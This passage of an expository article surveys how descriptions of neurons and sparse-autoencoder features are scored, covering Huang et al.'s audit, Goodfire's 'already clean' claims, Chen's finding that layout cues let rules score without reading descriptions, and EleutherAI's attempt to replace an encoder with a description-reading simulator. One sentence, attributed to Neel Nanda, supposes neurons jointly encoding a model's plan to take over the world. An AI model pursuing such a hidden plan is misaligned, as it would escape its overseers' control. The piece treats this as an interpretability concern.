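In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) evaluated the GPT-4 descriptions against a stricter standard. They took a description to mean that the neuron activates on *all and only* the strings that refer to a concept. For the description "references to years" to be true, the neuron must activate whenever a text refers to a year and stay inactive otherwise.

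This lets researchers count two kinds of error separately. If the neuron stays inactive on "in 1987", the description has produced a false positive, because it predicted a firing that did not happen. If the neuron fires on "kilometres", the description has produced a false negative. Each kind of error requires a different set of text. To find false positives, a researcher collects strings that refer to the concept, whether or not the neuron fires on them. To find false negatives, the researcher collects text on which the neuron fires and checks whether the description covers it. GPT-4 was given only excerpts of the second kind, so it had little information about where the neuron stayed silent on text that fitted the description.

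Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neuron was a causal mediator of the concept, meaning that information about the concept reaches the model's output through it. One way to test this is to run the model on two inputs and copy the neuron's activation from one run into the other. Suppose one prompt asks which year comes after 1987, and another asks which comes after 1995. If the model gets the year from the neuron, copying the neuron's activation from the second run into the first should push the answer from 1988 towards 1996. If the answer stays at 1988, the neuron may still be active on years, but this experiment gives no evidence that the model gets the year from it.

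The audit found high error rates and little or no causal effect even among the descriptions that the OpenAI method was most confident in. The errors are direct evidence against the descriptions, since "references to years" is a poor summary of a neuron that fails to fire on many such references and fires on much else. The weak causal effects are evidence against the further claim that the neuron plays the role its description suggests, although redundant neurons could be masking a real effect.

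Reading an explanation as "all and only" also requires more precision than an ordinary English phrase usually has. It's unclear whether "the nineties" refers to a year, for example, so two careful readers could count different errors for the same neuron. Huang and colleagues raise this problem and ask whether natural language is a good choice for explanations and whether single neurons are the right level at which to explain a model.

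### A neuron that changes its meaning with the corpus

Even a description that fits every example a researcher has looked at may only be true of one collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. They searched 164,246 sentences from a set of Quora questions for the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in layer 12. The top sentences seemed to follow a clear pattern, but sentences from other collections that activated the same neuron followed different patterns.

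They give two reasons for this. Common collections of text each cover only a narrow slice of the sentences people could write, and the geometry of BERT's activations makes the top sentences within one slice look alike. For example, suppose a neuron's value is the sum of two numbers, one that is high for sentences about prices and another that is high for sentences about rivers. In a collection of shopping questions, the second number is always close to zero, so the top sentences are all about prices, while in a geography textbook they are all about rivers. A researcher with only one of these collections would write a confident description, and every further example from the same source would confirm it.

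Held-out excerpts do not solve this problem if they come from the same collection as the original examples. The simulated activations will match the real ones for the same reason the description seemed right. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend running such experiments on several datasets, which would have immediately exposed the error in the invented case.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer must produce a number for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed several tests that need less compute. Two of them, detection and fuzzing, are now common.

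In detection, the scorer reads a description and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are also highlighted, and the scorer predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. For a feature that fires only on the word "hereby", the description "legal text" would help a scorer pick out the right passages in detection, since "hereby" appears mostly in legal writing. It would help much less in fuzzing, where the scorer has to distinguish a highlighted "hereby" from a highlighted "tenant" in the same contract.

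Both tests replace activation strength with a yes-or-no question, which is simpler and avoids the correlation's bias towards strong activations. But the answers contain less information, so a description could pass without indicating how strongly the feature fires.

Researchers often summarize the answers as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

The scorer's answer is correct if it matches the feature's real activity. If a feature is inactive on 99% of passages, a scorer that always answers "no" has an ordinary accuracy of 99%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a scorer that always answers "yes" or guesses at random.

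Balanced accuracy can be too high for broad descriptions of rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and its description fits those 10 and another 100. Sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 9,890 out of 9,990, or 99%, so the balanced accuracy is 99.5%. Yet only 9% of the passages that fit the description activate the feature. Balanced accuracy also depends on which passages are tested, and the way researchers choose the inactive ones can distort it.

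Paulo and colleagues used these tests to compare SAE features with neurons, and the features scored much higher. One possible reason is that features are active on far fewer tokens, which may make them easier to describe. To account for this, the researchers also tested neurons after keeping only the most active ones at each token and setting the rest to zero. The SAE features still scored much higher.

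Results like these supported the common practice of training an SAE before trying to describe anything. But they compare descriptions written by a particular explainer from a particular kind of evidence. If better explainers or tools found patterns in neurons that earlier ones had missed, the advantage of SAE features might shrink.

### Goodfire counts neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata, who had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons, now argues that this is largely what happened. On 15 October 2026, as a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. It argues that researchers misread the evidence that neurons combine unrelated concepts, and that a network's own neurons are a better place to start than an SAE's features. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's main estimates for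 Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. The distinction hardly matters in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons barely go below zero. In Qwen3-32B, the network calculates two weighted sums of the same input, a gate g and a second value u, and combines them:

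activation = [g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)] × u

The part in brackets is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so the gate determines whether the neuron responds. When it does, the sign of u determines the sign of the activation. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. With g = −3, it stays within 0.3 of zero in both cases. Positive and negative activations push the model's later activations in opposite directions, and the text that produces strong positive values may have little in common with the text that produces strong negative ones, so it makes sense to describe the two separately.

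The 90% is a share of poles, so the share of neurons that are clear at both ends can be lower. If one neuron in five has a single unclear pole and the rest have none, 90% of poles are clear but only 80% of neurons are clear at both ends. A neuron with two clear poles can also have two unrelated functions, one for each sign, so it might have looked polysemantic under the older way of counting.

The audit sorted poles by how many functions they appeared to have, rather than scoring each description by correlation. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. He examines neurons and their connections directly and uses AI agents to run large numbers of experiments that test possible explanations. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the percentages depend on thresholds. Such choices can matter a great deal. For example, ignoring weak activations would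 have made the Arabic-script feature look much more specific to Arabic script than it was.

### Finding the job behind a list of examples

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 he helped make it a standard example of polysemanticity, but he now thinks it responds to a V shape they share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is their shared underlying feature.

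The new description is better because, unlike "cats and cars", it predicts that the neuron will respond to the corner of a pool table and not to animals with rounder faces. Without such predictions, looking for a shared theme would be risky, because an imaginative person can find one in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that Italy produces them all. To find out whether the neuron responds to Italian products or the theme is just a clever reading of the list, a researcher would have to try other Italian products and the same products from other countries.

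When a neuron appears to have several functions, Cammarata thinks the usual reason is recursive generalization, in which the neuron learns one pattern and then related ones. One of his examples is a language-model neuron that responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He doubts that superposition, which would put unrelated patterns in the same neuron, explains much of what researchers have seen in real networks.

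He blames InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons on its architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but he judges that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data. This suggests that the difficulty was not an inevitable result of having too few neurons.

In another example, a neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Base64 strings in web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata suspected an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the strings, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali. Bricken and colleagues also had to decode Base64 to understand one of their SAE features. A search for the letters "pr" would miss both kinds of text, and someone studying the neuron with only a Bengali corpus might describe it entirely differently. A neuron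 that seems to have several meanings may therefore sometimes have a single meaning that the researcher hasn't recognized.

### Why 90% is not an improvement on 1.7%

News reports often set the new 90% beside the 1.7% from 2023. Mowshowitz objects that the two figures are not comparable, and the differences are considerable:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Goodfire, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
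| Unit | Neuron | Pole |
| Test | Simulated activations have a correlation above 0.7 with real ones | The pole has one main job, possibly with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | Roughly 90% |

A description can be right about a neuron's main function and still fail the older test. Suppose a neuron fires at 8 on one of six tokens and not at all on the others. Its description fits that token and three more, and the scorer predicts 10 for all four. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is only 0.32, although someone looking at the neuron's firings might reasonably say that it has one function. The description leaves out what distinguishes the activating token from the other three.

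According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL in a second audit and concluded that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error would usually shift that figure by no more than four percentage points. The 1.7% figure also came from GPT-2 XL, so most of the gap must come from better tools, a more lenient criterion, or both. Separating these explanations would require applying the 2023 scoring method to the new descriptions.

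*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (10 November 2026), reuses some of the older tests. It evaluates descriptions by detection and simulation, and by having a model write new inputs for a neuron. It also compares neurons with random directions, which is an important control because an agent determined to find a main function might find one for an arbitrary direction too. The paper concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable, and that they can be described concisely.

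Their way of counting meanings relies less on a reader's impression of the examples. They trace the smaller circuits that contribute to a neuron's firing and group these into modes, so two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them similarly. One neuron that mostly responds to Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Whether it has one main function or two depends on how much weight we give to rare cases. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what the neuron usually does, but the rare case may be the only one that matters for safety monitoring.

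Other recent work makes the choice of unit look less settled than it did a few years ago. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and uses them to trace circuits. This supports working with neurons directly, but sparsity doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a short, accurate description.

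*NeuronScope* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to Cammarata's. It uses several language-model agents to break a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions that a test could disprove, then groups similar conditions into clusters and describes each cluster separately. One example neuron has a cluster for causation and another for prepositions. The method found about five clusters per neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B before a final refinement step. Cammarata might well treat several of these clusters as arising from a single function. The two approaches could give the same account of when a neuron fires but different counts of its meanings.

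### What supporters and critics make of it

Some early reactions were extremely enthusiastic. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI said the day the essay was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, although his longer discussion in Hyperdimensional begins by warning that Cammarata may well be wrong. Mowshowitz finds the essay persuasive about how models form concepts, but thinks people greatly exaggerated what it means for AI safety. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited responses came from people outside interpretability research, while specialists were calmer. The specialists included Leo Gao, who had worked with Cammarata on the 2023 paper.

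Critics doubt the evidence and also dispute what it would show if it held up. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of the 2023 audit by Huang and colleagues, called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He said this before the companion paper appeared, and the paper's tests answer at least part of his complaint. But he also said that the underlying problems remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models, and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

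Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata can trace how the "iy" neuron came to respond to "do it yourself" and counts the phrase as an offshoot. But under the standard that Huang and colleagues used, a description that mentions only "iy" would be wrong every time the neuron fired on the full phrase, regardless of how the neuron came to respond to it.

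Nanda also doubts that describing neurons one at a time would be enough, because a model's behaviour depends on how they work together. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects, firing together with one for socks, could form part of a plan to take over the world. Both neurons' descriptions could be entirely accurate and still omit the plan. Cammarata's answer is that each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as filled-in words in a crossword limit the remaining ones. This works only if the descriptions are precise enough to rule things out, and Nanda questions whether they are.

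## Scores that can be earned without reading the description

A high score is evidence for a description only if the scorer needed the description to earn it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that on several public test collections that researchers already use, a simple rule that ignores both the description and the words of the text did better than language models that had read both.

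### A test item from Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores SAE features with their descriptions and test results. Chen examined its fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. In these tests, a scorer judges whether marked tokens fit a description. Each test has 20 passages on which the feature is active and five on which it is not.

The software cuts most active passages to 17 tokens, with the feature's strongest activation on the ninth, or middle, token. It then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in the passage, which nearly always includes the ninth. Inactive passages have no activations, so the software picks positions to mark at random. But it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so all the inactive passages in a test get marks in the same places, hardly ever on the ninth token. Inactive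 passages also get more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for active ones.

An invented test with five passages shows the pattern:

| Passage | Positions of the marks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 9 | Yes |
| Active | 9, 10 | Yes |
| Active | 8, 9 | Yes |
| Inactive | 3, 6, 12, 15 | No |
| Inactive | 3, 6, 12, 15 | No |

Someone who knew the pattern could answer every question without reading the text. On the real tests, answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, where guessing gives 0.5. Only counting the marks, and answering "yes" if the number differed from the number on inactive passages, gave 0.969. The language models whose answers Neuronpedia had stored averaged 0.838.

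Moving the activation away from the middle of the passage does not necessarily prevent high scores without the description. For 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia used 127-token passages in which the strongest activation could appear anywhere. The centre rule's score fell to 0.552, but the counting rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the stored scorers. Chen also built test items with the current version of delphi, the software that grew out of the work by Paulo and colleagues. Delphi always marks the same position in inactive passages, so answering "no" whenever that position was marked scored 0.978. Of the 50 test passages for each feature, 10 were among the examples the explainer had used to write the description.

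In simulation, where the scorer predicts an activation for every token, centred passages also reveal which token is likely to be active. Suppose a feature fires at 10 on the ninth token of all 20 active passages and nowhere else. Predicting 1 for the ninth token of every passage and 0 for the rest would give a correlation of 0.89, despite being wrong for all five inactive passages. On the 500 real features, this prediction gave an average correlation of 0.732.

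### How much the marks can reveal

Chen derives a limit on what any rule can score if it uses only the marks. Let q₊ be the share of active passages for which the rule says "yes", and q₋ the share of inactive ones. Then

balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + q₊ − q₋)

A rule does best by saying "yes" to exactly those patterns of marks that are more common on active passages. The largest difference it can achieve between q₊ and q₋ is the total variation distance (TV) between the marks on the two kinds of passage. To calculate it, take the difference in frequency for each pattern, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total. This gives

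balanced accuracy ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

For example, suppose a rule can see only the number of marks, which varies as follows:

| Number of marks | Active passages | Inactive passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

The differences add up to 120 points, so the distance is 0.6. No such rule can therefore score above ½ (1 + 0.6) = 0.8. Answering "yes" when a passage has one or two marks reaches this limit, because it is right for 80% of the active passages and 80% of the inactive ones. If the marks had the same distribution on both kinds of passage, the distance would be zero and every rule of this type would score 0.5.

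The limit shows how much of the available score the marks alone could account for. It doesn't apply to a scorer that also reads the text. A balanced accuracy of 0.979 implies an average distance of at least 0.958, so in Chen's reconstruction of the Neuronpedia tests, the marks on active and inactive passages hardly overlapped.

### Finding the right passage without the right token

OpenAI's 2023 neuron data has a different weakness: the order of the passages reveals which ones activate the neuron most. Each neuron's scoring set combines strongly activating passages with random ones, and the released files list the five strongest first. For 400 neurons, Chen ignored the descriptions and predicted 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the others. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published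 simulations, which used the descriptions.

GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages, so this doesn't mean it took a shortcut. Chen also thought of the rule after seeing the data, which makes its success less surprising. But the comparison shows how high a score is possible without knowing which token activates a neuron. For example, if a neuron fires at 8 on one token in the first of two four-token passages and is otherwise silent, predicting 1 throughout the first passage and 0 throughout the second gives a correlation of 0.38.

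Giving every token its passage's true average activation would score 0.288 on the 400 neurons. Chen therefore splits each correlation into a part from differences between passages and a part from differences within them. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, scored 0.197 on the same neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from distinguishing active passages from inactive ones, and only about 0.010 came from finding the right tokens within a passage.

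### Did the language models take the shortcut?

A rule's success doesn't prove that the language models on Neuronpedia used the same cue. Chen looked for passages where the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, and found only 16 per scorer among the first 50 features. The three scorers examined rejected all five inactive passages with a centre mark and accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages without one. They seem to have used the text, though 16 passages are too few to be sure. The scorers also tended to do better on features for which the counting rule worked well. They may have used the number of marks, or features that fire sharply may be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

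A scorer trained on such data is more worrying, because it can earn most of its score without the descriptions. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's stored passages and descriptions to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same network trained without descriptions scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On ordinary web text, where activations are not centred, the version trained with descriptions dropped to 0.193.

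The figure of 0.979 also depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the software's code, because Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks. Chen had to infer which version of the code had produced the tests. If the marks on inactive passages were instead at independently random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the stored scorers in only 523 of 1,001 tests. The counting rule's result is more certain because the rule does not use the marks' positions.

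A test that inflates scores can still rank features correctly. Chen investigated this with a preregistered comparison, in which the criteria were fixed before the analysis. Jev scored 49 features on both the stored passages and ordinary web text. If the layout of the stored passages determined the ranking, Jev's scores on them should correlate more strongly with the centre-only prediction than with its scores on ordinary text. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the centre-only prediction and 0.732 with the scores on ordinary text, so the test did not show that the layout changes which features look best.

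The study could have missed a modest effect. When Chen applied the same criterion to artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it flagged a problem only once the layout had a weight of about 0.6. The study is strong evidence against taking the level of a fuzzing score at face value, but it doesn't show that published rankings are wrong.

### Removing the cues

For the comparison on ordinary text, Chen cut windows of 64 tokens with the strongest activation at a random position, and added windows chosen without regard to the feature. Predicting the centre token now scored 0.003, and predicting the best single position for all features scored 0.015. Joining several of Neuronpedia's passages into a longer one had not worked, because the activations were still at the centre of each piece.

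These windows must be processed like the SAE's training data, in which each text begins with a special token. When Chen left the token out, the recalculated activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with Neuronpedia's values, because the SAE responded mainly to the first real word. Including the token raised the correlation to 0.98.

The other control shuffles the descriptions, so the scorer sees the same passages with a different feature's description. Any score that remains cannot come from the correct description. On the natural windows, Jev's correlation averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the real description did better for 46 of the 49 features. Jev must therefore have been using the descriptions, although a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations.

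TypeSafe AI does not disclose how Jev works or what data it was trained on, and Chen presents it as proof that a scorer can pass the shuffling test, not as a recommendation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, also passed, scoring 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. But Llama did no better than a baseline that predicts one fixed position per feature, chosen using the true activations.

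Fuzzing needs another change, because random windows alone would not remove the clues in the marks. Chen proposes copying the marks on each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active passage of the same length. The two sets of marks would then have the same distribution, so a rule that ignores the text would score 0.5 on average. Chen has derived this result but has not yet built the test.

### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

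A description can beat a shuffled one and still be poor. If a neuron responds only to pets, "animals" will predict its activations much better than "legal clauses", but it is still too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, studied whether common scores penalize such errors. They imagine a pet neuron and six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

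| Description | Share of activating pictures it covers | Share of covered pictures that activate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on the first measure, sensitivity, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on the second, precision. Only the overlap ranks "pet" above the other descriptions. The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

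Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scoring methods. They started with the correct labels for a neuron, then either removed half of them at random or added as many false labels as there were correct ones. A reliable method should give the altered labels a lower score. To pass, a method had to do this for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on real networks and in simulations. Five methods passed, including correlation, overlap and the F1 score.

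Balanced accuracy failed because it penalizes broad descriptions of rarely active neurons too little. If a neuron activates on 10 of 10,000 inputs, a description that correctly labels all 10 but also labels 10 inactive inputs as active still gets a balanced accuracy of 0.9995, while its F1 score is 0.67. This is a problem for fuzzing and detection results even when the marks and passages contain no shortcuts.

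Correlation passed with randomly sampled inputs but failed with OpenAI's mixture of top and random inputs, where adding false labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. This is because a small random sample contains few inputs that could show a description is too broad. Paulo and colleagues also acknowledge that sampling this way introduces bias, and explain that researchers do it to make scores less variable with little computation. Oikarinen and colleagues think this sampling explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions that OpenAI's method had scored highly.

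Tests on inputs that a language model writes from the description have the opposite bias. If a neuron responds to all cats but its description is "black cats", every generated example may activate it, and the test won't reveal that the description is too narrow. Passing both label tests doesn't guarantee that a method is sound, but a method that fails either one needs support from another kind of test.

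### Scoring the same feature again

A suitable method can still give unstable results. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features of two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the collection of text, the examples drawn from it, the explainer or the wording of the description. For comparison, they scored three types of SAE with everything else fixed.

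On Pythia-160M, the smaller of the two models, the draw of examples accounted for at least half the variance in simulation scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. One feature received nearly identical descriptions in five draws and a detection score of 0.650 every time, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Checking that repeated runs produce similar descriptions would therefore not have revealed this variation.

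To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which compares lasting differences between features with changes in the same feature's score:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that each feature keeps roughly the same score, and values below 0.5 are treated as poor. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the estimate was 0.86 when only the wording of the description changed, but −0.02 when the examples changed. Average detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across draws, but the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as randomly chosen features would. This matters to anyone who uses such scores to decide which features to study.

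The instability of the simulation scores may not apply to OpenAI's original method, because the published prompt asks for one number per text, while the paper describes the score as a comparison of individual tokens. Fuzzing scores were unstable under every change, including rewording, but they averaged only about 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia-160M, where 0.5 is chance. With so little difference between features, even small fluctuations would produce a low intraclass correlation.

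Changes between collections of text are also harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to program code should score differently on Wikipedia. That doesn't explain why rankings also didn't agree between the Pile and C4, two general collections. Chen found a similar limit when using Jev to choose the best of several descriptions for a feature. Two halves of the same test set gave different best descriptions for 25% to 31% of features, about as often as the stored passages and natural windows did.

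These results make it risky to compare scores from papers that used different procedures. Paulo and colleagues' comparison of SAE features and neurons is less affected because they applied the same procedure to both. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws of examples and reporting the stability of the scores and rankings, the text collection, the sampling method and the explainer. Their study used one scorer and one layer of each model, so scores could be more or less stable in other settings. A stable score can also be invalid, since the centre rule would give the same answers every time.

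## Replacing a feature extractor with a model that reads descriptions

If descriptions captured everything that matters about an SAE's features, a language model that reads them could replace the encoder. It would predict each feature's strength from the text, the decoder would turn those predictions into an activation, and the behavior of the model under study would barely change. Bills and colleagues had tried such a substitution with individual neurons. The research group EleutherAI tried it with an entire dictionary and described the results in a blog post, *Partially rewriting an LLM in natural language*. The post probably dates from between October 2024 and January 2025, because it calls the October 2024 paper by Paulo and colleagues the group's most recent work and doesn't mention a follow-up from January 2025.

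### How much has to be right

The model under study was Gemma 2 9B. The SAE worked on layer 11 and had about 131,000 features, around 50 of them active on any given token. The simulator, Llama 3.1, received a feature's description and 32 tokens of text, and predicted whether the feature was active on the last token.

If z holds the real feature strengths and z′ the simulated ones, Gemma's later layers receive b + Dz′ instead of b + Dz. Simulation therefore adds an error of D(z′ − z) to the SAE's own reconstruction error, which can already be large. EleutherAI cites earlier work in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the prediction loss as much as cutting training compute by 90% would have. For this reason, the researchers compared their results with Gemma running on the SAE's real features, not with unmodified Gemma.

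In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed Gemma's performance. To find out why, the researchers split the encoder's job into finding the active features, rejecting the inactive ones and predicting activation strengths.

They first asked how many active features a simulator would need to find. On 100 passages of 64 tokens, they kept only some of the active features, at their real strengths, and measured how Gemma's predictions changed. Keeping the strongest 20%, about ten features per token, changed the predictions roughly as much as using the full SAE. When they chose features at random, they had to keep most of them for the same result. A simulator can therefore miss many weak features without changing the predictions much further, provided it finds the strong ones.

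### Finding the active features

For each text, Llama judged all the active features and 1,000 inactive ones drawn at random. The researchers varied the descriptions, the size of the simulator and the information it received:

| Simulator and descriptions | Sensitivity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, descriptions from the strongest examples | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 8B, descriptions from examples of all strengths | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
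| The same, with each description's fuzzing score | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| The same, with each description's detection score | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 70B, descriptions from examples of all strengths | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Llama 8B after extra training on the task, descriptions from the strongest examples | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |

Giving the small simulator each description's score helped it find more active features than switching to the large simulator did. But those scores come from comparing descriptions with real activations, so the best results in the table depend on earlier measurements with the SAE. Extra training made the simulator better at rejecting inactive features but worse at finding active ones.

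Some of the errors might have been near misses, such as picking the wrong one of several base64 features. To check this, the researchers paired the predicted features with the active ones to make their directions as similar as possible. The paired directions were no more similar than expected from the share of exact hits, so near misses don't explain the low sensitivity.

The simulator found strongly active features more often than weakly active ones. This is the most encouraging result in the post, because Gemma depends most on the strong features.

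### Why 90% specificity is far too low

EleutherAI puts the specificity of the descriptions at about 90%. On a typical token, 130,950 of the 131,000 features are inactive, and wrongly reporting 10% of them produces 13,095 false alarms. With a sensitivity of 42%, the simulator also finds 21 of the 50 active features. The share of its reports that are correct is

21 / (21 + 13,095) ≈ 0.0016

so fewer than two in a thousand of the features it reports are active.

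The descriptions still contain some information, since a feature the simulator reports has about a 1 in 625 chance of being active, compared with about 1 in 2,620 for a feature picked at random. But someone who read the simulator's output as a list of what Gemma was representing would be wrong about nearly every entry.

Holding sensitivity at 42% and changing only the specificity gives:

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of reported features that are active | Balanced accuracy |
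|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,095 | 0.16% | 0.660 |
| 99% | 1,310 | 1.6% | 0.705 |
| 99.9% | 131 | 14% | 0.710 |
| 99.99% | 13 | 62% | 0.710 |

From the first row to the last, the list goes from almost useless to mostly correct, but balanced accuracy rises by only 0.05 because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, as if half of all features were active. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive cases, the simulator in the first row would make 42 correct reports and 10 false ones, so 81% of its reports would be correct. Its error rates are the same in the full dictionary, but there are about 2,600 inactive features for every active one, so almost all of its reports are false.

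Small tests also can't measure specificity finely enough. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI scored each description on 50 passages that activated the feature and 20 that did not. A description with 99% specificity would produce no false alarms on 20 inactive passages about 82% of the time, and would then look identical to one with 99.99% specificity. EleutherAI also chose the 20 passages at random, which it acknowledges is a weak test of precision. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", few random passages would show that "the word stop" is too broad a description.

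The AUC figures in the first table have a similar weakness. AUC is the probability that the simulator ranks a randomly chosen active feature above a randomly chosen inactive one. An AUC of 0.82 means that an active feature ranks, on average, below 18% of the inactive ones, or about 23,600 features. Oikarinen and colleagues found that AUC, like balanced accuracy, hardly penalizes overly broad descriptions of rarely active neurons. F1 penalizes them more, but here it was calculated on a sample with only 1,000 inactive features. With the same error rates over the whole dictionary, it would fall from about 0.25 to 0.003.

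A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. When EleutherAI counted a feature as active if Llama gave it a probability of at least 50%, the simulator reported about 9,000 features and found 40% of the active ones. At 99.9%, it still reported about 170 features, more than three times the true number, but found only about 1% of the active ones. Nearly all the features Llama was most confident about were therefore inactive.

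This many false alarms would outweigh the features that are actually active. If every feature had a strength of 1 and their directions were unrelated, the length of their sum would grow with the square root of their number. Fifty active features would then add up to a length of about 7, and 13,095 false alarms to about 114.

### Errors in strength

To test the third part of the job, the researchers told Llama which features were active and had it predict how strongly each one fired, from 0 to 9. The predictions correlated with the real strengths at 0.16 to 0.21, depending on the method, so they accounted for at most about 4% of the variation. Descriptions written from the strongest examples did best, although they had been worse for finding active features. The predictions correlated less well, at 0.08 to 0.11, with where each activation ranked within its feature's own range.

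Ordinary simulation scores are usually higher because they include the many tokens on which a feature is inactive. A description can therefore score very well in simulation, as in the earlier six-token example, without helping to predict how strongly the feature activates. A phrase such as "legal clauses", for instance, does not indicate which clauses should produce an activation of 2 and which an 8.

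### An easier test, and the damage that remained

EleutherAI also measured how much Gemma's predictions changed when it received only the active features that Llama had found. The researchers acknowledge that they were "doubly 'cheating'" because they used the features' real strengths and left out every feature that Llama had wrongly marked as active.

Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in its usual form is

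KL = Σ p · ln(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for each possible next token and q is the altered model's. Identical predictions give 0. If the original model was certain of the next token, a divergence of 10 would mean that the altered model gave that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

Even in this easier test, the divergence varied much more than with the full SAE. Methods that found more active features generally produced less divergence, but it could exceed 10 even when the simulator found over half of the active features, if it missed some of the strongest. The researchers say that finding fewer than half can be enough for "coherent" text, because those usually include most of the strongest features. This result depends on something other than the simulator removing the 13,000 false alarms.

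### The full replacement in a smaller model

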